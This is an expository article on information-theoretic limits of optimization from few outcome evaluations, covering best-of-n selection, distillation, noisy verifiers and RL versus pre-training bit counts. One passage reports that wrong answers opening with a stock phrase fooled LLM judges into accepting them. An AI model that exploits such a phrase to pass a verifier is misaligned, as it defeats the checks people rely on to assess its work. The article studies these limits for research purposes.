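# Information-theoretic limits on optimization from a small number of outcome evaluations

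## What is being counted in bits?

Breeders, engineers and people who train AI models often improve things by trying out a number of candidates and keeping the ones that do well. Information theory sets limits, measured in bits, on what a given number of trials can achieve. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely beforehand. However, "bits of optimization" can mean several different quantities, and a limit on one need not hold for the others.

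A *generator* is any process that proposes candidates, such as a language model. It gives each possible candidate some probability, and its probabilities before any selection are the *base distribution*. An *outcome evaluation* tests one candidate, either in the world or with an exact checker such as a program that verifies proofs, and returns a pass, a fail or a score. The experimenter keeps the winners, may retrain the generator on them so that it proposes more like them, and then repeats the process.

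The simplest form of selection is *best-of-n*. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) defines it as drawing n independent samples from the generator, scoring them all and keeping the one with the highest score. *Distillation* retrains the generator to produce directly what selection or search had to find. Alternating selection or search with distillation gives *expert iteration*, which *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) introduced for the board game Hex. The program searched ahead from each position for a good move, trained a neural network to imitate the moves it found, and used the new network to guide the next round of search.

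Candidates have become easy to propose, but in much of the physical world they are still hard to test. *SOO-Bench* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) notes that testing molecules and mechanical structures can be dangerous, costly or infeasible. In *SlowLab*, Ding and Feng (2026) built a simulated greenhouse to study how AI agents cope with slow experiments. Each trial occupies one of four compartments for 180 days, can't be revised once it begins, and shows its profit only at harvest. A year allows about two rounds of planting, or about eight finished trials. Agents could take noisy readings while the crops grew, but these did not improve any method's final recommendation across 48 simulated sites. Tests are also scarce in AI research. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) describes how scoring a single research proposal requires training a model to see whether the proposal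 helped.

Some fields can run many more evaluations. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory at Ginkgo Bioworks and tested 29,527 mixtures for making protein without living cells, in six rounds over six months. The cheapest mixture cost $422 per gram of protein, against $698 for the best published one. According to OpenAI, such laboratories can run thousands of reactions in the time a human team might run dozens, and the price of reagents then becomes the limit. Noise was still a problem. The team ran each mixture in four copies, and early on the variation between copies exceeded 40%. Reworking the reagent stocks brought the median down to 17%. The experiment is poor evidence of what selection alone can do, because partway through the team supplied a better DNA template and cell extract,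 internet access, and a preprint describing the previous record.

The shortage of tests matters for an argument about AI generators that pursue no goals of their own and only propose designs, which are then scored by real tests. If each outcome supplies only a few bits, such a generator seems to be under weak selection. The argument fails if training on the winning designs multiplies those bits.

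### Entropy, mutual information and divergence

The *entropy* of an uncertain quantity X is the average surprise on learning its value:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, and a roll of a fair eight-sided die has 3 bits. A flip of a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits, because you can usually guess the result.

*Mutual information* is the amount by which learning Y reduces, on average, the uncertainty about X:

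I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Suppose a fair coin lands out of sight and a witness misreports it one time in ten. The report leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the coin, so it carries 0.53 bits of information.

The *KL divergence* (after Kullback and Leibler) measures how far a distribution q lies from a reference distribution p:

D(q‖p) = Σ q(x) log₂ [q(x)/p(x)]

A generator that used to choose evenly among four designs and now always chooses the same one has moved by 2 bits.

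The last tool is a theorem, the *data processing inequality*. If Z depends on X only through Y, then

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

If a second witness hears only the first one's report, and also misreports it one time in ten, 0.32 of the original 0.53 bits about the coin remain. A perfectly accurate second witness would keep all 0.53 but could not add to them. *Odds Law* (2026) applies the theorem to show that verifiers working from the same evidence, however many are chained together, cannot reach a joint verdict more reliable than the best decision from that evidence. The theorem also applies to the shortcut in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, which replaces most real tests of research proposals with a model's predictions of their outcomes. Those predictions can contain only the information about the world that was already in the predictor and its records.

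### Four quantities

*Evaluation information* is the mutual information between the unknown facts about the world and the evaluation results. It depends on what the experimenter did not know beforehand. A test provides no evaluation information if everybody could have predicted its result, even if the test was expensive.

*Rarity* goes back to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, who wanted a measure of how powerful an optimizing process is. One collects all the outcomes that rank at least as high as the one achieved, works out what share of the whole space they make up, and takes the base-2 logarithm of the reciprocal. An optimizer with 20 bits of power can hit a target that is one in a million. His follow-up essay, *Measuring Optimization Power*, describes the same number as the improbability of an equally good outcome when no optimizer is at work. For a generator,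 the natural stand-in for "no optimizer" is the base distribution:

rarity(x) = −log₂ P(the base distribution yields an outcome at least as good as x)

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) also measures optimization against a default distribution. In its example, the second best of eight equally likely outcomes has 2 bits, because two of the eight outcomes are at least that good.

A commenter on *Optimization* objected that the measure ignores the number of evaluations, so exhaustive search usually comes out as the best algorithm. Yudkowsky had already suggested dividing by the resources used, and measuring bits per test does this with tests as the resource. The choice of default distribution is harder to defend. In the discussion under *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, one reader observed that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and that finding the right default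 may be the entire problem. A generator with definite probabilities settles the choice, but retraining it makes good designs common, so they are hardly rare relative to the retrained generator. Anyone who adds up rarity over several rounds therefore has to keep measuring from the original base distribution.

*Distribution shift* is the KL divergence of the selected or trained generator from the base distribution. It measures how much the generator changed, whether or not it improved. A generator that repeats one useless design has a large distribution shift.

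*Score gain* is the rise in expected quality, measured in the units of the score. In the simulated greenhouse, the score is margin in euros per square metre. Ding and Feng report that a statistical search starting from a standard grower's setting gained 4.28 euros per square metre over that setting in its year of trials. Rarity cannot replace score gain because it is based on a ranking, which does not show how much better the first option is than the second.

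### The best of eight designs

Suppose the generator drew eight designs independently, about as many as that greenhouse can finish testing in a year. Assume also that no two are equally good, the tests have no noise, and nobody had reason beforehand to favour any of the eight.

Eight candidates can be ranked in 8! = 40,320 ways, all equally likely in advance, so learning the full ranking provides log₂ 40,320 ≈ 15.3 bits of evaluation information. Exact scores could provide more. Best-of-8 uses only the identity of the winner, which is one of eight equally likely possibilities and so provides 3 bits. The remaining 12.3 bits are unused unless someone also trains on the other seven candidates.

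To measure rarity, let u be the share of the base distribution's output that a design beats. For a random draw, u is uniform between 0 and 1, and the rarity in bits is −log₂(1 − u). The natural logarithm is easier to work with and gives the rarity in *nats*, each worth 1.44 bits. The quantity −ln(1 − u) follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, and the largest of n such draws has mean 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) uses the same reduction to exponentials to derive bounds for best-of-n. For eight draws, the sum is 2.72 nats, or 3.92 bits. A single untested design averages 1.44 bits, so selection raised the average rarity by 2.48 bits.

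The distribution shift follows from the same u. All eight draws fall below a given u with probability u⁸, so the winner has the probability density 8u⁷ where an unselected design has the density 1. Averaging the logarithm of that ratio over the winners gives, for general n,

D = ln n − (n − 1)/n

which for n = 8 is 1.20 nats, or 1.74 bits. Earlier papers had treated this formula as exact. Beirami and colleagues proved that it is an upper bound, and that the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ nats, where δ is the probability of the generator's likeliest output. If no design has more than one chance in a million, the error for n = 8 is about 0.0001 nats. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) makes the corresponding point for language models, whose individual responses are nearly all improbable.

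None of the figures in bits capture how much the score improves, because that also depends on how the scores are distributed. The best of eight designs is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean if scores are normally distributed, and 1.72 if they are exponentially distributed, with most designs mediocre and a few outstanding. In both cases, the best design scores higher than a fresh draw from the generator eight times in nine.

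The formula can greatly overstate the shift if the test returns only pass or fail. Beirami and colleagues give an example in which a generator has two equally likely outputs and only one would pass. As n grows, the formula's value increases without limit, but the true shift never exceeds 1 bit.

| Quantity | Best of 8, full ranking | Best of 8, pass or fail, half pass |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation information | 15.3 bits, of which selection uses 3 | 8 bits |
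| Average rarity of the design kept | 3.92 bits | 1.00 bit |
| Distribution shift | 1.74 bits | 0.96 bits |
| Score gain | 1.42 standard deviations (normal scores) | pass rate rises from 50% to 99.6% |

With the full ranking, the winner's average rarity is higher than the 3 bits used to select it, while pass-or-fail tests provide eight times as many bits as the rarity they produce. The ratio between bits of selection information and bits of rarity is therefore not fixed, even in this simple case.

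Distillation can make the difference between the figures much larger. If the experimenter trains the generator to produce only the winning design, and the base distribution gave that design one chance in a million, the distribution shift is about 20 bits. Three of those bits come from the test results, which picked the winner from eight designs. The other 17 reflect only which eight designs the generator happened to propose.

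### Two disputed claims

The first claim is that each evaluation supplies a bounded number of bits. *Verification with Transfer* (2026) has a precise form of it. Let Θ stand for the unknown facts, Z for the reply to one test, and k for the number of different replies that the test can give. Then, given everything that happened before and the choice of what to test,

I(Θ;Z) ≤ H(Z) ≤ log₂ k

The first inequality holds because a reply cannot reveal more than the uncertainty about the reply itself, and the second holds because entropy is greatest when all k replies are equally likely. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, gives figures for both ceilings in a related case, the training of language models to predict text. Each "reply" in that case is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the ceiling is about 16 bits based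 on vocabulary size alone, or about 11 bits once one knows how common each token is. The bound is a theorem, but how close real tests come to it is open to argument.

The second claim is that distillation cannot add to the bits that the evaluations supplied. If those bits measure information about the unknown facts, the claim again follows from the data processing inequality. Given the base generator, the retrained one depends on those facts only through the record of the experimenter's tests and their results, so it cannot contain more new information about them than the record does, whatever the training method. The dispute is about a stronger reading, which the inequality does not imply, that training the generator on N bits of test results can raise the rarity of its outcomes by at most N bits.

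Some results seem to count against the stronger reading. In Hex, Anthony and colleagues found that a search guided by their distilled network won 97% of games against the same search without it, whereas doubling the number of search steps gave a win rate of only 56%. The network had learned from games that the program simulated itself. The rules of Hex already implied everything in those games, so play improved a great deal without any new information about the world.

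*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) addresses a similar puzzle in *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), the training of a language model on automatic right-or-wrong scores of its own answers. Each score provides about one bit of information and may cover an answer hundreds of thousands of tokens long, yet strong gains can appear after as few as ten training steps. The essay, which describes itself as speculative, accepts this bit count and proposes that a few bits suffice when all of them are relevant to the task and the base model is already close to succeeding. If that is right, a little information from evaluations can accompany a large score gain, and the bit count alone cannot show that selection was weak.

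## How much can one evaluation reveal?

Few tests reach the cap of log₂ k bits for k possible replies. To see why, write the evaluation information as

I(Θ;Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|Θ)

where Θ again stands for the unknown facts and Z for the reply. H(Z|Θ) is the uncertainty about the reply that would remain for someone who already knew all the relevant facts, so it measures the noise in the test. H(Z) itself falls short of log₂ k by the KL divergence of the predicted replies from an even spread over all k. A test therefore reaches its cap only if it has no noise and the experimenter had no idea which reply would come.

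### Pass or fail

Suppose a test returns only pass or fail and never makes a mistake, and the experimenter expects a pass with probability p. The average information is then

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

*Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026), a paper on training language models with pass-or-fail rewards, differentiates the entropy h of an attempt with pass probability p to find its maximum. The slope is log₂[(1 − p)/p], which is zero only at p = 1/2, where h is 1 bit. The entropy is about 0.81 bits per attempt if a model solves a problem in two of eight attempts, and about 0.54 bits if it solves it in one of eight.

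| Predicted pass rate | Average information | Information if it passes | Information if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 10% | 0.47 bits | 3.3 bits | 0.15 bits |
| 1% | 0.081 bits | 6.6 bits | 0.0145 bits |
| 0.1% | 0.011 bits | 10 bits | 0.0014 bits |

At a 1% pass rate, twenty tests yield at most about 1.6 bits on average. There is an 82% chance that all twenty fail, in which case they supply only 0.29 bits in total. A single success supplies 6.6 bits, because it rules out 99% of what the experimenter had thought possible. A particular set of tests can therefore exceed the 1.6-bit limit, which applies only to the average. Large gains are rare, since a pass that supplies b bits has a probability of 2⁻ᵇ.

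The p in the formula is the probability the experimenter assigns to the candidate being tested passing, which can differ from the share of all candidates that pass. Suppose half of a generator's designs work, but an expert can sort them by eye into a pile where 90% work and a pile where 10% do. Testing a design from either pile gives the expert 0.47 bits, because she can already predict the result fairly well, while a novice who can't tell the piles apart gets a full bit.

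### Several tests in a row

Experimenters usually choose the next candidate in the light of earlier results, and one might hope that clever choices would lift the cap. The *chain rule* for mutual information shows that they can't. It splits the information in a whole record of n tests into one term per test:

I(Θ; record of n tests) = Σ I(Θ; Zᵢ | xᵢ, record of the first i − 1 tests)

Here xᵢ is the candidate chosen for test i. The choice adds no term to the sum because the experimenter makes it from the existing record, perhaps with some randomness independent of Θ. *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves this step for an agent that picks each course of action by drawing one hypothesis at random from its current beliefs and acting as if it were true. Only the observations that follow the draw provide information about Θ. Each term is at most the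 entropy of that test's outcome, so n pass-or-fail tests supply at most n bits. The total also can't exceed the experimenter's initial uncertainty about Θ.

The results of n pass/fail evaluations often provide well under n bits in total because they overlap. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a maths problem with one right answer, and four are correct. The attempts contain at most five different final answers, and the right answer is either one of those or none of them. With only six possibilities, the results can provide at most 2.6 bits about which answer is right, although counting them separately at a 50% pass rate would give 8 bits.

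Adaptive choice can bring the experimenter closer to the cap. If one of 1,024 components is faulty, testing a single component yields 0.011 bits on average, while testing half of them together yields 1 bit. Ten such tests, each halving the remaining candidates, find the fault. *Bayes-Optimal Entropy Pursuit for Active Choice-Based Preference Learning* (2017) studies a similar problem, in which a person repeatedly picks a favourite from a few options and sometimes answers wrongly. The information from each question depends only on the noise and on how likely the questioner thought each reply, so earlier questions matter only because they shape those predictions.

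Basing each question on earlier answers may give no advantage if the experimenter can ask about any group of possibilities. *On Decentralized Estimation with Active Queries* (2013) describes a noisy version of twenty questions, in which several error-prone respondents help to locate a target. Questioning them in turn, with each question based on the previous replies, can remove at most as much uncertainty as questioning them all at once. This maximum is the sum of the information that each respondent's answers can carry. *Unequal Error Protection Querying Policies for the Noisy 20 Questions Problem* (2016) relates adaptive questioning to sending a message with feedback from the receiver, and a fixed list of questions to sending it without feedback.

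An experimenter with a generator has much less freedom and can usually test only whether one complete design works. The answer is usually no. Earlier results then help a great deal, because they point to designs with a reasonable chance of passing.

### Tests that make mistakes

Now let the test report the wrong result with probability f, whether the candidate is good or bad. The chance of a *reported* pass is q = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)f, and the information about the candidate is

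I = h(q) − h(f)

This is largest when p = 1/2, where it equals 1 − h(f), the *capacity* of the test. *Three Concepts* (Myllymäki and Tirri, 2005) gives a capacity of about 0.53 bits for a test that errs 10% of the time, the same as for the unreliable witness to the coin flip.

Noise removes a larger share of the information when successes are rare. When 1% of candidates are good, a 10% error rate cuts the average information per evaluation from 0.081 bits to 0.025, a loss of about 69%, compared with 47% when half are good. Of every 1,000 candidates, 10 are good and 9 of them pass, but so do 99 of the 990 bad ones. A reported pass therefore raises the chance that a candidate is good only from 1% to about 8%. This provides 0.15 bits of information, compared with 6.6 bits from a pass in an error-free evaluation.

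Repeating the test helps, but it is inefficient. In *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms*, MacKay considers a disk drive that corrupts one bit in ten. Storing every bit three times and taking a majority vote cuts the error rate to about 3%, but reaching one error in 10¹⁵ by repetition takes about sixty drives. Claude Shannon proved that better codes exist, which spread each piece of data over many stored bits. Myllymäki and Tirri point out that with such codes two drives would be enough, because 1/0.53 is less than 2. Someone who can only test whole designs one at a time can't easily do the equivalent and has to repeat tests instead. Three tests of the same fifty-fifty candidate, each with a 10% error rate, supply 0.86 bits, whereas single tests of three unrelated candidates supply 1.59.

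Even automatic checkers of mathematical answers are noisy. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models them as channels with separate rates for accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones. It cites an analysis in which over 38% of the answers that a rule-based checker had rejected were correct, often because the checker did not recognise an equivalent form. That figure is a share of the rejections, not the rate at which the checker rejects correct answers. The paper also cites language models used as judges that accepted 35% to 66.8% of wrong answers that opened with a stock phrase about solving the problem step by step. If half of the answers are right and the judge never rejects a right one, each verdict gives 0.44 bits of information about whether the answer is right at the lower acceptance rate and 0.19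 bits at the higher.

Cai and colleagues correct for such errors by rescaling the reward so that it equals the true reward on average. By the data processing inequality, rescaling can't restore the lost information, and it also makes the reward more variable. Yet in their experiments, models trained with the corrections did nearly as well as models trained on error-free rewards. The lost information apparently mattered little in that setting, where the trainers could collect a great many verdicts, but it would matter more with eight greenhouse trials a year. The correction also assumes that errors don't depend on the content of the answer, which is false if a particular phrase fools the judge. The researchers acknowledge this and report that the method still works under some more complicated kinds of noise. Repeating the evaluation doesn't fix an error caused by such a phrase, because the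 phrase will probably fool the same judge again.

### Scores and rankings

A numerical score can supply more than one bit, but far fewer than its printed digits suggest. If the candidates' true scores and the measurement errors both follow normal distributions, with standard deviations σ and τ, one measurement supplies

I = ½ log₂(1 + σ²/τ²)

One evaluation can give half a bit of information if the errors are as large as the real differences between candidates, and 3.3 bits if the differences are ten times as large as the errors. When the errors and differences are equally large, measuring one candidate four times, as the robotic protein laboratory did with its mixtures, gives 1.16 bits, while measuring four different candidates once each gives 2 bits. Repeats can still be worthwhile if the aim is to be sure about one promising mixture.

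A detailed outcome, such as a plant's whole growth record or a program's full error log, has a higher limit on the information it can reveal than a single score does, because it can take many more distinguishable values.

Selecting only the best design discards much of this information. In the earlier example with eight noiseless designs, the i-th design can rank in any of i positions among those tested so far, so its test supplies log₂ i bits. The first test supplies nothing, the second 1 bit and the eighth 3 bits. Together, the eight tests supply the 15.3 bits of the full ranking. Recording only whether each design beat the best so far keeps 5.2 bits, and recording only the final winner keeps 3. The gap grows quickly with the number of candidates. For 1,000 designs, the full ranking contains about 8,500 bits and the winner's identity about 10.

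### Comparing reinforcement learning with next-token prediction

In an October 2025 essay published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the philosopher Toby Ord applied the one-bit cap to language models. He compared reinforcement learning with *pre-training*, in which a model learns to predict the next token of existing text. Early in pre-training, each token can provide at most 11 to 16 bits of information. Tokens provide less information as the model gets better at predicting them, and Ord estimates about 3 bits per token for most of pre-training.

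Ord checked this against the size of GPT-4, which he put at about 10¹² parameters, or 3 × 10¹³ bits of storage, trained on about 10¹³ tokens. That also comes to 3 bits per token, and he was surprised by how close the figures were. The agreement is weak support, since both sizes are rough and the check assumes that all of the roughly 30 bits used to store a parameter could hold learned information.

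Reinforcement learning with pass-or-fail rewards provides at most 1 bit per attempt, however long the attempt is. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, used about 12,000 tokens per problem on a mathematics competition, and its May 2025 version used about 23,000. Attempts of that length provide less than 0.0001 bits per token. For tasks that would take a person an hour or more, Ord guessed that an attempt takes about a million tokens of output, which would provide less than one bit per million tokens. He concluded that the shift to reinforcement learning reduces the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* adds that generating a long answer also takes much more computation time than reading a text of the same length.

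These ratios combine two effects, the length of each attempt and the small amount of information it returns. If an answer is only one token long, only the second effect remains. Pre-training then provides the right token, while reinforcement learning provides only whether the model's own guess was right. For an untrained model with 100,000 equally likely tokens, the right token provides 16.6 bits, about 92,000 times more than the average of 0.00018 bits from the verdict on a guess.

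Anyone who has seen the right token can work out whether a guess was correct, so the token must supply at least as much information as the right-or-wrong signal in reinforcement learning. Suppose we extend this comparison to trained models by setting −log₂ p, where p is the model's probability for the right token, against h(p). Above p = 1/2, the result is wrong because it puts reinforcement learning ahead. At p = 0.9, for example, the figures are 0.47 bits for reinforcement learning and 0.15 for the right token.

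The mistake is to compare the surprise of one particular result with an average over all results. Pre-training should also be measured by an average, the entropy of the model's whole prediction. If a model gives three tokens probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, then on average seeing the right token supplies 1.49 bits, and learning whether a guess drawn from the same probabilities is right supplies 0.91. If only two tokens are possible, both methods supply the same amount. Correcting the error removes the supposed advantage of reinforcement learning for good models, but it doesn't change the factor of 92,000 for the untrained model, because all tokens are equally likely there and the surprise equals the average.

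How much that factor matters depends on where training starts. Raising the pass rate from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000 increases the average information per attempt from 0.00018 to only 0.0015 bits. If every tenfold rise in the pass rate took the same amount of computation, a model trained from scratch would spend most of its training learning almost nothing per attempt. But the regularities researchers have found in pre-training concern prediction error, and there is no good reason to assume pass rates follow the same pattern. In practice, developers also avoid most of these low pass rates by pre-training the model and choosing problems it can sometimes solve.

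Ord's later essay, *How well does RL scale*, connects the shortage of bits with slow progress. It estimates that a gain comparable to the step from one GPT generation to the next, which took about 100 times more computation in pre-training, would take about 1,000,000 times more in reinforcement learning. If performance rises linearly with the logarithm of computation, a fixed penalty, such as needing 10,000 times as much computation for every bit, can't explain this difference, because it shifts the line sideways without making it less steep. Ord's estimate implies a line only a third as steep, so for a shortage of bits to explain it, the information per unit of computation would have to keep falling during training.

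The computation per training step may well grow, because models tend to write longer answers as training goes on. If the length grows in proportion to the number of steps, total computation grows with the square of that number, so 100 times the computation allows only ten times the steps. That would make the line half as steep and account for part of the slowdown that Ord estimates.

### What the bits are about

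Counting bits does not measure how useful each one is. Ord acknowledged that whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always relevant to the task, while the exact wording of a hasty comment on a web forum hardly ever is. He also stressed that his figures are upper limits, which a model may not reach under either method. Graded rewards would raise the limit for reinforcement learning, in theory to 32 bits if the reward is a 32-bit number, but he doubted that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from one.

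Let W be the part of the unknown facts Θ that matters for some task. A token of text may supply 3 bits about Θ as a whole but almost none about W. At 10,000 tokens per attempt, reinforcement learning at its ceiling supplies as much relevant information per token as pre-training if only one bit in 30,000 from the pre-training text concerns the task. At a million tokens per attempt, the break-even point is one bit in 3 million. For a narrow skill such as solving competition geometry problems, one in 30,000 is not an absurd guess for text from the whole internet, but for general knowledge it clearly is. So the raw ratio of bits doesn't determine which method teaches a particular skill more efficiently.

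Ord similarly suggests that reinforcement learning succeeds because the few bits it provides are concentrated on the tasks that developers train for, and that the shortage of information will show up as a lack of breadth. His examples are earlier game-playing systems from the AI company DeepMind. One was superhuman at Go but could not play noughts and crosses against a child, and training a system on one Atari video game usually made it worse at learning another. Pre-trained language models start with far more general knowledge than those systems had, so the comparison is only suggestive. A better test would measure how much reinforcement learning on one set of tasks improves a language model on unrelated ones.

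## How many evaluations does it take to find a rare good outcome?

Suppose that exactly one of 2²⁰ designs (about a million) works, and that nobody has a reason to favour any of them. We can label each design with a different string of 20 binary digits, so identifying the right one takes 20 bits of information. The number of tests needed depends on what each test can examine.

If a test can only accept or reject a complete string, guaranteeing that the experimenter finds the right one takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 tests. The last string needs no test, because it must be right if all the others have failed. Twenty tests followed by a guess cover 21 strings, so they succeed with probability 21/2²⁰, or about one in 50,000. But if the experimenter can check each digit separately, twenty tests reveal the whole string.

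Either kind of test can supply at most one bit. Checking a digit supplies the full bit, but a whole string is so likely to be rejected that the first such test supplies only 0.00002 bits on average, and twenty of them supply about 0.0004 bits in total.

Droste, Jansen and Wegener (2003), in *Upper and Lower Bounds for Randomized Search Heuristics in Black-Box Optimization*, studied how the number of tests depends on the kind of score each test returns. They count every test up to and including the first test of the best candidate. The table uses the same count for the 20-digit string.

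| What each test reports | Possible replies | Tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole string is right | 2 | 524,288.5 on average |
| Whether one chosen digit is right | 2 | 21 |
| How many digits are right | 21 | at most 21 |
| How many digits are right before the first wrong one | 21 | 11 on average |
| The total weight of the right digits, with weights 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on | 2²⁰ | just under 2 on average |

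In the last row, the first score shows which digits are wrong, and the second test confirms the corrected string. In the row above, each test gives about 2 bits, because the first untested digit is right half the time, the first two are right a quarter of the time, and so on.

Droste and colleagues also prove a general lower bound. A search strategy is a tree that branches at each test according to the reply, and it must contain a node for every candidate that could be the best. If there are N such candidates and k possible replies, the average number of tests is at least ⌈log_k N⌉ − 1, where the brackets mean rounding up. For yes-or-no replies and 2²⁰ candidates, the bound is 19 tests. Checking digits comes close to this bound, while checking whole strings takes about 27,600 times as many tests as the bound.

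A more detailed score doesn't always help. Suppose the score is the number of ones in the string, except that one secret string gets the top score. Droste and colleagues show that finding the secret string takes as many tests as if the score were pass or fail, because the experimenter can predict every other score in advance. Common search methods do worse than random guessing here because they move toward the string of all ones. Even when every string except the best has a better neighbour one digit away, the path of improvements can wind through so many strings that the number of tests still grows exponentially with the length of the string.

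These bounds count tests and ignore computation. For example, to find the largest group of people in a network who all know each other, one can test every pair, work out the largest group from the results, and then test that group. With 20 people, that takes 191 tests. The number of tests grows roughly with the square of the number of people, but nobody knows a fast way to do the calculation for large networks. *Black-Box Search by Unbiased Variation* (2010) argues that ignoring computation gives low bounds that popular search methods typically don't reach, and it proposes a more restricted model.

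### What the generator has to contribute

A search through a generator's complete designs usually resembles the case in the first row of the table. *Verification with Transfer*, an October 2026 preprint by Hazar Yueksel, works out how much help such a search needs.

Without help, a searcher sees only rejections until the first acceptance. The searcher could therefore fix the order of attempts in advance, apart from random choices unrelated to the answer. With n tests and a final guess, the searcher can try at most n + 1 answers, so the probability of success is at most the combined probability of the n + 1 most likely answers. Choosing each attempt based on earlier failures can't raise this limit.

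Now suppose the searcher also has information from elsewhere, such as a theory or a generator trained on related designs. If M answers are equally likely beforehand and exactly one is right, the least outside information that guarantees success within n exact tests is

B = log₂[M/(n + 1)]

For M = 2²⁰ and n = 20, the outside information must supply 20 − log₂ 21 ≈ 15.6 bits, enough to narrow about a million strings down to 21. The twenty tests supply only the remaining 4.4 bits. Eight tests, about a year's trials in the simulated greenhouse, would supply 3.2 bits, and a thousand tests would supply about 10.

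Each additional bit of well-placed outside information halves the number of candidates the tests have to cover. With 16 bits, 15 tests are enough, and with 17 bits, 7 are. Increasing the number of tests from 20 to 41 reduces the outside information needed by only one bit.

A generator that spreads its probability evenly over 21 strings, including the right one, has the necessary 15.6 bits. But if it draws its proposals independently, as in best-of-n, it will sometimes repeat a string, so twenty draws include the right one only 62% of the time. To raise that to 95%, the generator would have to propose the right string with a probability of about 14% on each draw, which is 17.2 bits above its original one-in-a-million chance.

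Accepting some failures greatly reduces the outside information needed. A shortlist of 21 strings that contains the right one only half the time carries 6.8 bits on average. That is half of the 15.6 bits carried by a shortlist that always contains it, minus one bit because the searcher doesn't know whether the right string is on the list.

The chance of success depends on the form of the information as well as the amount. Yueksel compares two sources of hints about which of 256 equally likely answers is correct, with 15 tests allowed. The first divides the answers into sixteen equal groups and identifies the right group, which gives 4 bits and guarantees success. The second reveals the exact answer half the time and otherwise provides no information. It also gives 4 bits on average, but the probability of success is only 53%. Revealing the answer 55% of the time increases the average information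 to 4.4 bits but raises the probability of success to only 58%. In the 20-digit case, a generator that had the exact answer on 78% of problems and no information on the others would have 15.6 bits on average and would still fail on almost 22% of problems.

### Is an exact test worth more than one bit?

According to the preprint, an exact test is worth more than its one bit of capacity because the searcher can submit an accepted answer immediately. This is true when a lucky guess is accepted, which can supply all 20 bits at once.

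On average, though, the preprint's bounds imply that an exact test replaces at most one bit of outside information. A searcher with no tests needs 20 bits to be certain of the answer. One test reduces this to 19 bits, and twenty tests reduce it to 15.6. The first test replaces a full bit because it can decide between two remaining strings. Each later test replaces less than the one before, because it adds only one more string to the list the searcher can cover. Subtracting one bit per test therefore underestimates the outside information needed, giving zero bits after twenty tests instead of 15.6.

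Yueksel is the preprint's only author and used AI tools to help develop the theory and draft the proofs. The proof checker Lean has verified all the numbered results except two clauses about a planning algorithm, taking two published theorems as given. This is good evidence that the theorems follow from their definitions. This evidence doesn't cover the experiments or the unnumbered remark about an exact test being worth more than one bit.

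### What easier tasks can buy

A searcher can get the missing 15.6 bits by first solving related tasks that are easier to test. *Verification with Transfer* calls these "source tasks" and examines how many the searcher must solve.

A source task with a yes-or-no answer supplies at most one bit, so the average number of source tasks must be at least the number of bits of outside information required. If the number of source tasks is fixed, a searcher with twenty tests of complete strings needs at least 16 source tasks. Sixteen ideal source tasks would leave 16 possible strings, and 15 tests would then find the right one. If source tasks and tests count equally, the shortest plan that guarantees success uses 20 in total, almost all of them source tasks. Without source tasks, the same guarantee takes more than a million tests.

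If the searcher can design the source tasks freely and only one answer is right, the average number needed for certainty is less than two above the information bound. Ready-made tasks can be much less efficient, because their results may also depend on facts that have nothing to do with the answer. Suppose each source task reports only whether one digit of the string matches the position of some hidden switch. The searcher learns nothing about the digit from the result until another task reveals the switch. The searcher needs 17 source tasks instead of 16 if all the tasks involve the same switch, and 32 if every digit has its own. Yueksel proves that for a class of such problems, the excess over the rounded-up information bound equals the number of tasks used to learn irrelevant facts.

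Alternating between source tasks and tests of complete answers gives the searcher no advantage when the tests are exact, there are fixed limits on the number of both tasks and tests, and the tests don't affect the source tasks. We can run any alternating strategy while pretending that every test fails, solve the source tasks it calls for, and list each answer it would have tested. Testing the listed answers afterwards succeeds whenever the original strategy would have.

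Alternating between tests and source tasks can still reduce the average number of source tasks the searcher has to solve. Suppose there are three possible answers, with probabilities of 80%, 10% and 10%, and only one test. A searcher who tests the likeliest answer first needs to solve a source task only if that answer fails, which happens 20% of the time, while a searcher who has to finish the source tasks before testing must always solve one. These results also assume that the searcher fully uses every hint, but a small neural network that Yueksel trained used all the hints on the smallest problems and none on the largest.

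### When the verifier makes mistakes

If the test can be wrong, an acceptance no longer ends the search. Twenty exact tests were enough for the shortlist of 21 strings, but suppose each test errs 10% of the time. Testing all 21 strings once then produces two false acceptances on average, and a searcher who picks at random among the accepted strings is right only 38% of the time.

The order of hints and tests also matters when tests can be wrong. Suppose the answer is a single binary digit, the searcher may test it once, and the test is wrong 1% of the time. To be certain of the answer, the searcher needs a full bit of outside information if the hint comes before the test, but only 0.08 bits on average if it comes afterwards, because the hint then only has to indicate whether the test was wrong.

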